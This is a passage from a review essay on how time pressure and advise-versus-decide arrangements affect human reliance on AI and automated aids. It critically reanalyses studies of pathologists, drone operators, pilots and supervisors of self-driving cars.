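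In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells to give a reliable result, so a bad estimate can lead to the wrong treatment. Participants estimated 20 images alone and, two weeks later, did so again with help from an image-recognition model the researchers had trained. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

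The countdown increased the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone, and from 11.7 to 12.2 points when they had the AI's help. The first increase was barely statistically significant, and the second was not significant.

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one common test requires. They counted the cases where an expert's first estimate was on the right side of the threshold but the final estimate was on the wrong side, as was the AI's. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates without the countdown and in 19 of 280 with it, or about 7% each time. These are shares of all estimates made with AI help, so the share of wrong AI outputs that experts accepted must be higher. Across both conditions, the advice moved more estimates to the wrong side of the threshold (38) than to the right side (29), even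 though it reduced the average error.

These mistakes were just as frequent under time pressure, with 19 cases in each condition, but they were larger. The final estimate was off by an average of 28 percentage points with a countdown and 19 without one. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for significance because there were so few cases.

They also measured how far people aligned with the AI. If $F$ is the final estimate, $I$ the first one and $A$ the AI's, the score for one image is

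$$\frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

The score runs from 0 for someone who repeats her first estimate to 1 for someone who adopts the AI's. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it (p < 0.01). This suggests that pressure increases reliance, but the score ignores the direction in which an estimate moves. If an expert first says 30%, the AI says 50% and two weeks later she says 20%, she has moved away from the AI and still scores 0.25. People's estimates vary from one day to the next, and probably vary more when they are in a hurry, so some of the increase could come from this variation rather than from the AI's advice.

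Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reanalysed the data with a method that takes direction into account. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own, and its weight was greater under the countdown. Participants who were more experienced, or had been more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI.

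Even this result needs a comparison group. An expert's second estimate and the AI's estimate both depend on how many tumour cells are in the image, so they will tend to agree even if she ignores the AI. If time pressure makes her first estimate less reliable, it will also predict her second less well, and the statistical model will attribute more of the second estimate to the AI. A group that made both estimates without AI would show how much of the AI's apparent influence arises this way.

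The 2026 paper uses the same 28 people, so it is not a replication. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a paper on confirmation bias in pathology, also has 560 estimates and alignment scores of 0.49 and 0.55, so it appears to describe the same experiment. The three papers are best counted as one study.

### Which part of the decision gets shorter

When people answer, see advice and answer again, a deadline can fall on either answer. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two deadlines separately. The time people had to study the problem before their first answer had no consistent effect on reliance across tasks. The time for the final decision had a clearer effect. People given longer to reconsider were more likely to follow the AI, so time pressure at that stage reduced reliance. Overall,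 participants tended to stick to their first answers.

One explanation for this surprising result is that a deadline favours whichever answer a person has first. Someone who has already answered can keep that answer without further work, but to switch she must read the advice, compare it with her own reasoning and decide that she was wrong. If time runs short, she keeps her answer. Someone who sees the advice before forming a view starts with the advice as her answer, and she needs time to find a reason to reject it.

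Several of the other results fit. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points when the advice came with the puzzle and by 8 points when it came after the person's own answer. The pathologists had given their first estimates two weeks earlier and probably remembered few of them. With ten seconds to decide and the AI's figure in front of them, they aligned with it more. Hua and colleagues put no limit on the final answer, so their participants could reconsider. The fall in RSR that Haduong and Smith found does not fit, because their participants had answered first but still gave up more right answers under the deadline.

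Researchers disagreed about the effect of time pressure before the current research on AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite two experiments on automated aids with opposite results. *Automation Dependency and Performance Gains under Time Pressure* (Rice, Hughes and colleagues, 2008) found that people depended more on an aid when time was short. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) found that people relied less on aids in time-critical situations.

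"30 seconds per decision" therefore doesn't fully describe the time pressure in an experiment. One operator may see the AI's crash site at once and have 30 seconds to approve it. Another may spend 25 seconds choosing her own site and then have 5 seconds to compare it with the AI's. These are different kinds of pressure. A shorter limit is likely to make the first operator rely on the AI more, and may well make the second rely on it less.

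### Less checking, weaker evidence or a head start

Researchers have proposed several reasons why time pressure might increase reliance on advice, including that people check less. In a medical search task that Hua and colleagues describe, participants searched X-ray images less when they had both a short time limit and an automated aid. A highly reliable aid still offset the harm time pressure did to their performance.

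*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports a related experiment in which participants looked for target objects with and without an automated aid. Accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure. Most of the loss came from missed targets, which increased by 9.4 percentage points, while false alarms increased by 4.0. This is roughly what we would expect if people stopped looking too soon. Accuracy across both levels of pressure was 86.3% with the aid and 88.3% without it, so an automated aid does not always improve accuracy.

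Another possibility is that people are as willing to check the advice as before but have less information to check it against. Hua and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of each first answer. When the system was right, participants switched to its answer on 30% of the pairs where they had only guessed and on 6.7% of those where they had been definitely sure. When it was wrong, the figures were 33% and 6.7%. How sure people felt apparently determined whether they switched, and a shorter look at two faces makes their first answer less accurate.

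A third explanation is anchoring. Swaroop and colleagues expected people to take early advice as a starting value, or anchor, and adjust from it as they think. Under time pressure, people stop adjusting sooner and end up nearer to the anchor. Rastogi and colleagues (2022), cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found that people predicting students' performance moved less far from the AI's prediction when they had less time.

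The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick choices between two options, makes it possible to separate these explanations. It treats a decision as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. Imagine a marker between two boundaries, with "accept the AI's answer" at the top and "reject it" at the bottom. As the operator takes in evidence, the marker drifts towards one boundary with a good deal of random jitter, and she responds when it gets there. Three quantities determine what she is likely to do:

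- **Drift rate ($v$):** how strongly the evidence pushes the marker. It is positive if the evidence favours accepting and negative if it favours rejecting.
- **Boundary separation ($a$):** how much evidence she needs before she responds. A cautious person has boundaries far apart, and a person in a hurry moves them closer together.
- **Starting point ($z$):** where the marker begins, between 0 at the lower boundary and $a$ at the upper one. Halfway means that she leans neither way.

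If we measure evidence in units that set the noise to 1, the probability that she accepts is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1 - e^{-2vz}}{1 - e^{-2va}}$$

The invented figures below show the effect of each kind of change. In every case, the evidence points in the correct direction and is equally strong whether the output is right or wrong.

| Operator | Strength of evidence | Boundary separation | Starting point | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted |
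|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with plenty of time | 1 | 2 | 50% | 12% | 88% |
| Leans towards the AI, with plenty of time | 1 | 2 | 70% | 29% | 96% |
| Same leaning, but answers hastily | 1 | 1 | 70% | 48% | 87% |
| Same leaning, but has weaker evidence | 0.5 | 2 | 70% | 48% | 87% |
| Answers hastily and leans further | 1 | 1 | 85% | 70% | 95% |

The hasty operator and the one with weaker evidence accept exactly the same outputs, so a researcher who records only choices can't tell them apart. In the model, the hasty operator decides four times as fast, so response times are worth recording even if speed itself is of no interest.

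The table also shows how a fixed initial attitude to the AI can look like growing trust. An operator whose initial attitude never changes accepts 29% of wrong outputs when she has time and 48% when she hurries, because in a hurry she doesn't collect enough evidence to overcome it. But she also accepts fewer right outputs when she hurries. If people accept more of both right and wrong outputs, their initial attitude has probably changed. If they accept more wrong outputs and fewer right ones, as some of Haduong and Smith's participants did, haste or poor evidence is the likelier cause.

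*Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University (van Rossum, 2025), fitted the model to the choices of 74 participants. They judged patterns that looked like QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human expert that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Each participant worked both with sufficient time and under time pressure. The advice affected decisions mainly by shifting the starting point towards the advised answer. The shift was larger when the advice was good and when time was short.

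The source of the advice mattered too. With enough time, people who got the 60% advice from an AI initially leaned against it, which van Rossum interprets as algorithm aversion. Time pressure weakened this aversion but did not make people follow the better AI advice more. With a human adviser, pressure increased agreement only when the advice was good. These are subtle differences for a student project of this size, particularly since each participant had only one kind of adviser. The thesis is better evidence that the model can detect a shifted starting point than that AI and human advisers differ in exactly this way.

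The model suits only choices between two options that take a second or two, and it assumes that the advice is there before the evidence starts to accumulate. An operator who spends 30 seconds comparing crash sites on a map is deciding more deliberately, and a pathologist who estimates a percentage isn't choosing between two options.

### When relying more is the better policy

Relying more on advice under time pressure can be reasonable. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should follow the adviser whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. A deadline lowers her accuracy but not the adviser's, so she should follow it more often.

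In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, which gave half marks for a second-best medicine, unaided people scored 66% without timers and 51% with them. The adviser scored 70%, only slightly better than unaided people without timers but much better than those with them. People who saw its advice with the puzzle scored 77% without timers and 74% with them. Timers lowered this group's score by only 3 points, compared with 15 for unaided people, even though overreliance rose by 18 points.

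With early advice, participants took 76 seconds per puzzle without timers and 41 seconds with them. In a 20-minute block, they could therefore treat about 16 aliens without timers and 29 with them. Multiplying by the scores gives about 12 points in the slower block and 22 in the faster one, but the points lost to wrong and second-best medicines would also rise, from just under 4 to more than 7. The faster pace might be worth the extra mistakes in an emergency ward with a long queue, but not if each mistake kills someone and the other patients can wait.

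In the face-matching experiment, the system was right 92.3% of the time and participants knew it, while their own first answers at 2 seconds were right 62.8% of the time. In every block, they should have relied on the system far more than they did, so switching to its answers more often under time pressure brought them slightly closer to the best policy. In the hotel-review experiment, the adviser was right on only half of the chosen reviews. Participants didn't know its accuracy, and following it more often would not have helped them. The same increase in reliance will raise accuracy if the experimenter uses an excellent adviser and lower it if the adviser is useless.

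Task difficulty matters in a similar way. If a task is so easy that people do well in two seconds, a two-second limit changes little and the adviser has nothing to add. This may be what went wrong in Hua and colleagues' first attempt. If a task is so hard that people do little better than chance with unlimited time, as with fake reviews, a deadline can't lower their accuracy much. Time pressure can affect reliance most when people would do the task well with enough time but badly in a hurry.

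Before adding any AI, a researcher can check whether the time limits are short enough to matter by testing people without advice at several limits. If accuracy is the same at every limit, the shorter ones probably create too little pressure to change how useful the adviser is. If accuracy falls as the limits get shorter, the size of the drop shows how much more people should rely on an adviser of known accuracy, which gives the researcher a standard for judging whether they rely on it too much.

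The experiment also needs enough wrong outputs. An adviser that is right 92.3% of the time makes two mistakes in a block of 26 cases, which is realistic but too few to show much about how one person handles mistakes. To show each participant 20 mistakes per time limit at that accuracy, a researcher would need 260 cases per limit, or 780 for three limits. Making the adviser worse would shorten the experiment, but it would also change how much people ought to rely on it. Keeping the adviser realistic therefore requires longer sessions or many more participants.

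## Comparing an AI that advises with one that decides

In the experiments on deadlines, the human was in the loop. Tolmeijer and colleagues compared people in the loop, whose expert advised, with people on the loop, whose expert decided. Both groups were in the same experiment, with the same dilemmas and 30 seconds for each decision. Their reliance on the expert did not differ significantly. However, the two versions of the task were so similar that even a real effect of the arrangement would have been hard to find, so the result does not establish that an organisation's choice between approval and veto hardly matters.

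### Two emergencies and two experts

Tolmeijer and colleagues analysed the choices of 428 people (average age 26) from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. In a simulation, a mentor trained them as drone operators. One group then had to decide where to bring down a terrorist drone heading for a stadium. The other group dealt with an explosion at a chemical factory. Toxic gas was spreading, and their drone could take a limited supply of gas masks to only one place in time.

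Everyone completed two missions of four decisions each.

| Factor | Versions | How it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Expert advises, or expert decides and the participant may veto | Between participants |
| Emergency | Terrorist drone, or gas masks | Between participants |
| Expert | Human in one mission, AI in the other | Within participants, in random order |
| Time limit | 30 seconds per decision | Same for everyone |

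The study used no actual AI, and the researchers scripted the choices of both the human expert and the AI expert. They kept the quality of the advice the same and pretested the experts' pictures so that neither looked more trustworthy, competent or just. Any difference in how people treated the two probably came from what they already believed about humans and machines. The paper appeared in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and those beliefs may have changed since.

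In both arrangements, the expert's option was the default and participants who disagreed had to choose another, so the in-the-loop version was not quite a system that waits for approval. For participants, the two arrangements differed mainly in how the training and the screen described the expert's role. Everyone learned in training that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome.

The terrorist drone kept approaching on the map until it was too late to shoot it down. Tolmeijer and colleagues do not say whether the expert's choice took effect if a participant had not answered by then. They deliberately left the damage from doing nothing vague, to prevent unwanted learning during the missions. What happens when the person does not respond is usually the main difference between an AI that advises and one that decides, and this design removes it.

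After the training and before the missions, participants had to answer a question about how the interface worked, such as how to veto the expert's decision. Of those who took part, 141 answered incorrectly, and 475 answered correctly and finished in time. Excluding the people who failed makes sense in an experiment about judgement, but an employer could not assume that every operator knows how to use a veto after one short training session.

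### The same numbers with opposite goals

The published example used the same three options in both emergencies. The figures are the chance that people die at each crash site or that the gas masks save them.

| Site | Chance | People | Expected number | Chance that nobody dies, or that nobody is saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 34 | 28.2 | 17% |
| B | 51% | 87 | 44.4 | 49% |
| C | 48% | 92 | 44.2 | 52% |

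In the gas-mask mission, a participant who dreads saving nobody should fly to A. One who wants to save the most people on average should fly to B, which is very slightly better than C. The only argument for C is the chance of saving 92 people instead of 87.

With the terrorist drone, A has the fewest expected deaths and the lowest maximum death toll, but people will probably die there. A participant who wants the best chance of killing nobody should choose C and accept the risk of 92 deaths. B is hard to defend because deaths are more likely there than at C and the expected number is slightly higher. Its one advantage over C is that at most 87 people would die. Reasonable people will therefore mostly disagree over whether to choose A or B when the task is to save lives, and over A or C when it is to avoid killing.

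This analysis assumes that everyone at a site lives or dies together. A participant who reads "a 83% chance of killing 34 people" might instead think that each of the 34 has a separate 83% risk. On that reading, about 28 people would die at A and about 44 at B or C, with little variation, and some deaths would be almost certain at every site. A would then be the obvious choice, and there would be no dilemma. Tolmeijer and colleagues asked a question about the probabilities, but they used the answers as a control variable and did not exclude people who got it wrong.

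### How often people accepted the expert's choice

Tolmeijer and colleagues predicted that people would rely less on the AI than on the human expert, because they would be averse to algorithms in ethical decisions and would see humans as more morally responsible. The results did not support this prediction. The table converts the published switching rates into acceptance rates.

| Decision within the mission | Human expert accepted | AI accepted | Published p-value |
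|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 48% | 0.558 |
| Second | 51% | 45% | 0.454 |
| Third | 54% | 61% | 0.002 |
| Fourth | 57% | 62% | below 0.001 |
| Average | 53% | 54% | none given |

Participants accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often than the human expert's in the last two decisions, as the paper's abstract states, but accepted the human's more often in the first two. Over all four, the difference is about one percentage point. The results are evidence against strong algorithm aversion in this task, but they give little support to a general preference for the AI.

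Some of the p-values also don't fit the percentages. Tolmeijer and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only people who accepted one expert's choice and rejected the other's. In the second decision, the gap of 6 points amounts to about 26 of the 428 participants. Even if every participant had treated the two experts differently, the p-value would be at most about 0.3, so the published 0.454 is too high. The published p-value for the AI's rise from 61% to 62% between the third and fourth decisions, below 0.001, is too low, because even allowing for rounding, that rise amounts to at most eight or nine people.

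The researchers may have put a p-value next to the wrong comparison, since the rise from 45% to 61% between the second and third decisions could easily be significant at that level. They published their cleaned data, so anyone could check. Until someone does, the AI's lead in the last two decisions is weaker evidence than its p-values suggest.

It is also unclear how much the experts influenced anyone. The experts chose the option with the best odds in half of the decisions and the option with the best expected number in the other half, so a participant who ignored them and always used one of these criteria would still agree with them in two decisions out of four. Average acceptance was 53% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from such participants. A group that faced the same dilemmas without an expert would have shown how much the advice added.

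Participants relied more on both experts as the mission went on, with a larger increase for the AI. Tolmeijer and colleagues think reliance rose because neither expert had made a grave mistake so far. They suggest it rose more for the AI because people tend to regard machines as objective, an assumption known as the machine heuristic. Participants may also have grown tired of comparing probabilities and left the default in place, which would explain why acceptance of both experts rose but not why it rose more for the AI.

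Whatever the reason, higher acceptance here says nothing about overreliance, because the experts never gave clearly bad advice.

### Thirty seconds for everyone

Tolmeijer and colleagues mention that mental shortcuts often have more influence under time pressure, and that this may have increased reliance on the AI. Their experiment can't test this idea because every participant had the same 30 seconds. Testing it would have required a second group with more time or no time limit.

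The 30-second limit may not have been very tight. If each of the 47 people excluded for lateness missed only one of their eight decisions, participants missed about 1.2% of all deadlines. Most people could evidently click on something in time, though they may have done so without comparing the three sites. With so few missed deadlines, the two arrangements would have produced similar outcomes even if the simulation had treated silence as refusal in one and consent in the other.

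Tolmeijer and colleagues report that the groups differed slightly in size because exclusions were uneven. The exclusions also seem to vary within the paper. The degrees of freedom in several tests of trust and responsibility imply about 469 participants instead of 428, so those analyses apparently still included most of the 47 excluded participants.

### More capable but less moral

After both missions, participants rated the two experts side by side on a trust questionnaire that separates capacity from morality.

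| Trust score | Human expert | AI | Effect size ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 5.15 | 5.66 | 0.52 |
| Moral | 5.00 | 4.46 | 0.30 |
| Overall | 5.11 | 5.36 | 0.24 |

The effect size is the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations. An effect size of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

Participants could also mark a word as not fitting an expert. On average, about 121 people did so for each moral word when rating the AI, compared with about 45 when rating the human. Participants often marked words such as "sincere" and "has integrity" this way. The questionnaire's moral score averages only the words a participant considered applicable, so it mixes the views of participants who thought the AI less moral than the human with those of participants who thought morality did not apply to it.

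Since the two experts gave equally good advice, the higher rating for capacity can't reflect better performance. Participants seem to have assumed that an AI would be good at a task full of probabilities. The direct comparison at the end may also have led them to exaggerate the contrast, as people often do when they rate two things side by side.

Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that trust in the AI's abilities mattered more for reliance than doubts about its morality. This is plausible, but participants accepted the AI's and the human expert's choices almost equally overall, so there was little difference in reliance to explain. A stronger test would be whether people who rated the AI as more capable also accepted more of its choices.

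### Who was responsible

At the end of each mission, participants rated how morally responsible each party was for the collateral damage, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The human expert averaged 4.39, the AI's seller 3.81, its programmer 3.69, and the AI itself 2.64. Participants considered themselves equally responsible whether they had worked with the human or the AI.

Tolmeijer and colleagues describe this as a shift of responsibility from the AI to the people who make and sell it. However, they asked about programmers and sellers only in the AI mission. In the human mission, they did not ask about the officer who had trained the human expert or the service that employed him. If they had, participants might have spread responsibility more widely there too.

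The participants' equal ratings of themselves contrast with a newer result from Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026). *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* reports four experiments in which about 1,800 people in total read about a two-member team that had made a harmful mistake with bank loans. In one of the versions where participants imagined being on the team themselves, they rated their own responsibility at 55.6 out of 100 when their partner was an AI and at 45.3 when it was another person. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that an AI has less freedom to choose, so the human is the one who could have acted differently.

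The two papers' results may differ because participants received different instructions. The bank scenarios did not specify who had caused the mistake, so readers had to divide the responsibility themselves. The drone operators knew from their training that they were ultimately responsible, whichever expert they had. Telling participants who is responsible could easily hide an effect that appears when responsibility is uncertain. The drone operators also made real choices in a simulation rather than just imagining a job.

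Tolmeijer and colleagues had also expected responsibility ratings to depend on whether the expert advised or decided, particularly when the expert was human. This made no significant difference to how participants rated themselves, the human expert or the AI. Only the programmer's rating differed significantly (p = 0.016), and that result is a weak basis for a theory. The published averages are 3.69 when the AI advised and 3.7 when it decided. The rating also depended on which expert participants met first, but the paper gives opposite directions for this effect in its results and its discussion.

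Taking away people's choice can change how responsible they feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 online participants monitored an autonomous delivery drone through ten critical situations. They had up to seven seconds to pick an action each time, a limit the researchers did not vary. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the six actions available, and participants could also reject them all. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

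Faas and colleagues found that people with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, with no significant differences among the latter three groups. They conclude that a designer can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. If so, people should feel about equally responsible under the two arrangements in the stadium case, since participants could choose any of the three sites in both.

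*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* suggests that, when assigning responsibility, observers may distinguish a reviewer who evaluates a recommendation independently from one who only confirms it. The scenarios differed in several ways at once, so it is unclear which difference produced this distinction. If observers do judge this way, they might blame an operator differently under approval and veto even if she feels equally responsible under both.

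### Whether advising or deciding made a difference

For reliance, Tolmeijer and colleagues tested the arrangement with a logistic regression, which estimates how a factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no result. The coefficient was 0.369, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.766 and a p-value of 0.068. Because the coefficient is on a logarithmic scale, it corresponds to an odds ratio of

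$$e^{0.369} \approx 1.45$$

with an interval from about 0.97 to 2.15. If people in one arrangement accepted 50% of the expert's choices, this estimate would put the other arrangement at 59%. The interval runs from 49% to 68%. The data are therefore compatible with almost no difference and with a difference of 18 percentage points. Even the central estimate of 9 points is larger than the gaps of 7 and 5 points between the AI and the human expert that the paper presents as a finding.

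Tolmeijer and colleagues do not give separate acceptance rates for when the expert advised and when it decided, and their description of the regression leaves its direction unclear. A reader therefore can't tell in which arrangement people were more compliant.

The researchers nevertheless suggest, based on this result, that the degree of control matters less than expected as long as a human is ultimately responsible, and that designers should pay more attention to how AI can improve ethical decisions. In their later discussion of the experiment, Christen and colleagues write that the level of control does not seem to affect trust in the expert. A p-value of 0.068 is a poor basis for telling designers to worry less about control, because failing to establish a difference is not evidence that the arrangements are equivalent.

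To show equivalence, researchers must first choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, say 5 percentage points in either direction. They then check whether a confidence interval, usually a 90% one, lies entirely within those limits. If acceptance in the first arrangement were 50%, the 90% interval here would run from about 51% to 67%, well past the upper limit of 55%, so the result fails the test.

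Showing that the two arrangements differ by less than 5 percentage points would take many more people. If people accept about half of the expert's choices under both arrangements and each person makes one decision, researchers would need about 1,700 participants per arrangement for an 80% chance of showing this. If each person made eight decisions that were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.1), about 360 per arrangement would be enough. The standard error in the published regression is about as large as one yes-or-no result per participant would give, so the analysis may not have made full use of the eight decisions.

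Tolmeijer and colleagues acknowledge that the change in the expert's autonomy was subtle. They chose the opt-out design with experts in the field, who did not expect fully autonomous AI for such tasks. The researchers think taking the human out of the loop altogether could have a substantial effect.

In an online experiment with 292 participants, some people delegated a prediction task completely, while others could adjust the recommendation they received. Unlike the drone dilemmas, the predictions had right answers. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) reports that the adjustments made the final estimates less accurate, and that people were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones. People could therefore accept recommendations equally often under two arrangements but catch the serious mistakes in only one of them.

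A sharper comparison of approval and veto would keep the dilemmas and the map but change what each arrangement requires of the participant. In the loop, the screen would show the AI's proposal with nothing selected, and the drone would do nothing until the participant chose a site. On the loop, the drone would carry out the AI's choice when the time ran out. Participants would know this in advance and would see what happened when they didn't respond. The experiment would also need at least one shorter deadline, so that participants sometimes fail to respond in time.

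## Supervising a system that acts unless stopped

When silence lets the AI's choice take effect, the operator has to be quick as well as right. To stop a bad action, she must notice that something needs her attention, understand that the system is making a mistake, and press the button, all before the action takes effect. She succeeds only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

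The system helps an operator in the loop notice a problem by pausing for a decision, but an operator on the loop may have to notice it unprompted. A longer deadline helps her if she is slow to understand the problem or act on it, but not if she never looks at the right part of the screen.

### Four drones and thirty seconds to object

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002), Ruff, Narayanan and Draper tested operators who searched for targets with up to four simulated drones. The operators used manual control, management by consent (the system acts only if the operator approves) or management by exception (the system acts unless the operator vetoes it). *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reports that management by consent gave the best performance and the best situation awareness, which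 means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A second experiment by Ruff and other colleagues in 2004 found no such difference.

Cummings and Mitchell object that both experiments applied one level of automation to the whole job. Controlling a drone involves keeping it in the air, steering it along a route and managing its mission and weapons. A drone can fly itself without human approval but still need approval before it fires. In their own mid-2000s experiment, they therefore gave everyone the same automation for flying and navigation and varied only the help with the mission.

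The 12 participants, recruited for their drone, military or flying experience, each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Every strike had to happen within a set time window. Each participant completed two 30-minute sessions, a quiet one with 7 unexpected events and a busy one with 13. These events included new threats and system failures. Three people used each version of the software, which followed programmed rules rather than a trained model.

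| Version | What the computer did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed targets and times in a table | The operator |
| Passive | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested moving strikes | The operator |
| Super-active | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired by itself | The computer, unless the operator vetoed |

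In the super-active version, a coloured box appeared up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, and the operator could use it to veto the action. She had to catch strikes on cancelled targets. Superiors announced cancellations in a chat window, and the box looked the same whether the strike was right or wrong, so she had to connect it with a message she had read earlier.

Operators destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet ones, a significant difference (p = 0.034). They had at most 36 chances to make this mistake in the busy sessions and 24 in the quiet ones, which gives error rates of about 19% and 4%. The true rates may be higher, because some drones did not reach every cancelled target.

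The super-active group made more of these mistakes than the passive and active groups, which Cummings and Mitchell interpret as complacency and possibly automation bias. They conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons. But the difference between the groups was not significant, and eight mistakes among 12 people are too few to support much of a comparison. The manual group also made more mistakes than the passive and active groups, although it had no automatic firing to defer to.

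The count also combines two different mistakes, both of which the paper calls errors of commission. A manual operator makes one by firing on a cancelled target, and a super-active operator makes one by failing to veto the computer's decision to fire. Even in the super-active group, failing to veto would not show automation bias if the operator had overlooked the chat message, because she would have had no contrary evidence in mind.

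The super-active group did somewhat better than the others on questions about the current situation (p = 0.084), probably because they had less to do and more time to watch. They were no better at predicting what would happen next. An operator who sees a question in the chat window knows to look for the answer, but nothing in a firing box shows her that there is anything to look for.

The active group, whose software gave the most advice, scored worst in the busy sessions. The software highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once. Operators could ask to postpone a strike, and a request made at least 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed. The software's predictions were fairly reliable for the next five minutes and much less reliable for 10 to 15 minutes ahead, but busy operators treated them all as equally likely. They kept requesting postponements for problems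 that might never arise and neglected what was happening at the time.

Cummings and Mitchell contrast this poor result with the advantage of consent in the 2002 experiment, because the active version was the closest of their four to management by consent, though not very close. The active software gave advice about the schedule and left the weapons to the operator, while the super-active software fired the weapons and gave no scheduling advice. The two versions therefore differed in what the computer worked on as well as in who made the final decision, and we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

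One overloaded operator concentrated on two drones at a time, ignored the others for a while, and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, didn't notice for nearly five minutes that one was circling uselessly over its target, and missed six. The first strategy worked better here, but it is riskier on the loop, where a neglected drone still fires.

### Pilots who approved what they had not understood

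Asking an operator for approval draws her attention to a decision, but she may still not see what is wrong with it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. The automation was a flight computer, not an AI adviser in the current sense. The researchers varied the time pressure, the display and the type of problem.

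Every descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction had incompatible requirements, or the flight computer carried out a sensible instruction inappropriately. The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not disallow or correct what the computer proposed.

The pilots did worst when the problem lay in how the computer carried out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss a conflict when the computer did more than they expected. For example, a pilot might accept a change of altitude, and the computer might also change the speed. Once she sees that the new altitude is correct, she has no reason to check the speed. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

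This is a problem of understanding, and it affects people who can veto an action at least as much as people who must approve it. A pilot who doesn't expect a speed change will not think to check for one under either arrangement. The experiment shows that experienced professionals with the power to refuse a bad action can still approve it, and that they do so more often in a hurry. All the pilots worked under management by consent, so it does not show whether they would have missed more under management by exception.

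### Watching a car with no alarm

In the drone experiment, a box announced every action. A person supervising a self-driving car may have to spot the dangerous moment without any announcement. Kaneko and Yamada (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation*, simulated this situation with video clips from a car-mounted camera. They recruited participants through a Japanese crowdsourcing service and analysed responses from 49 people with an average age of 46.5.

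The clips came from an existing driving dataset, but the researchers told participants that a self-driving car had filmed them. Participants pressed the space bar whenever they felt the situation was dangerous and wanted to intervene. Pressing it turned a coloured frame from green to red. The AI supposedly performed well in the first 7 of the 22 scenes, worse than a human in the next 9, and well again in the last 6. The screen also displayed how capable the AI was at the time.

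Kaneko and Yamada counted it as overtrust if a participant didn't intervene during the nine poor scenes. They used the word to mean believing that the AI is better than it really is, but they inferred this belief from the absence of a key press. Someone who distrusted the car but saw nothing dangerous in the clip would also be counted as overtrusting it.

The rule also treats a whole stretch of poor driving as a time when people should intervene. But a car that drives worse than a human on average still does the right thing at most moments, and a supervisor who leaves it alone at those moments makes no mistake. To identify overreliance as this report defines it, the researchers would have needed to mark each moment when the car was about to do something wrong, then count how many of those moments each person let pass.

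Participants also could not change anything by intervening, because the car was in a recorded clip. A driver in a real car may cause an accident by braking for no reason, or fail to prevent one by waiting too long. Dekker and Woods studied that trade-off with air traffic controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers, who had reason to care about both mistakes, whereas participants in the video task faced no consequences for either.

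The researchers mainly aimed to predict overtrust before it occurred, so that a system could warn the person in time. Their statistical model correctly predicted the next step of each drive 97.8% of the time, compared with 83% to 85% for simpler models that extrapolate from past values. This comparison probably overstates their model's advantage. Its inputs include the performance of the AI and of the human, and overtrust was defined so that it could occur only when the AI performed worse than the human. Those inputs are therefore enough to rule out overtrust whenever the AI performed at least as well as the human.

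Kaneko and Yamada applied the same approach to an older experiment in which 194 people and an AI looked for potholes. Every case of overtrust the approach predicted was real, but it missed 28% of the cases that occurred. A warning system built on it would rarely give false alarms but would fail to warn people in more than a quarter of the cases where they overtrusted the AI.

The video experiment also can't show how quickly people step in. The researchers divided the clips into ten-second windows and recorded only whether a participant intervened in each. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers almost 140 metres in that time, so the data don't distinguish a driver who reacts at once from one who reacts after the collision.

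### From the alarm to the decision

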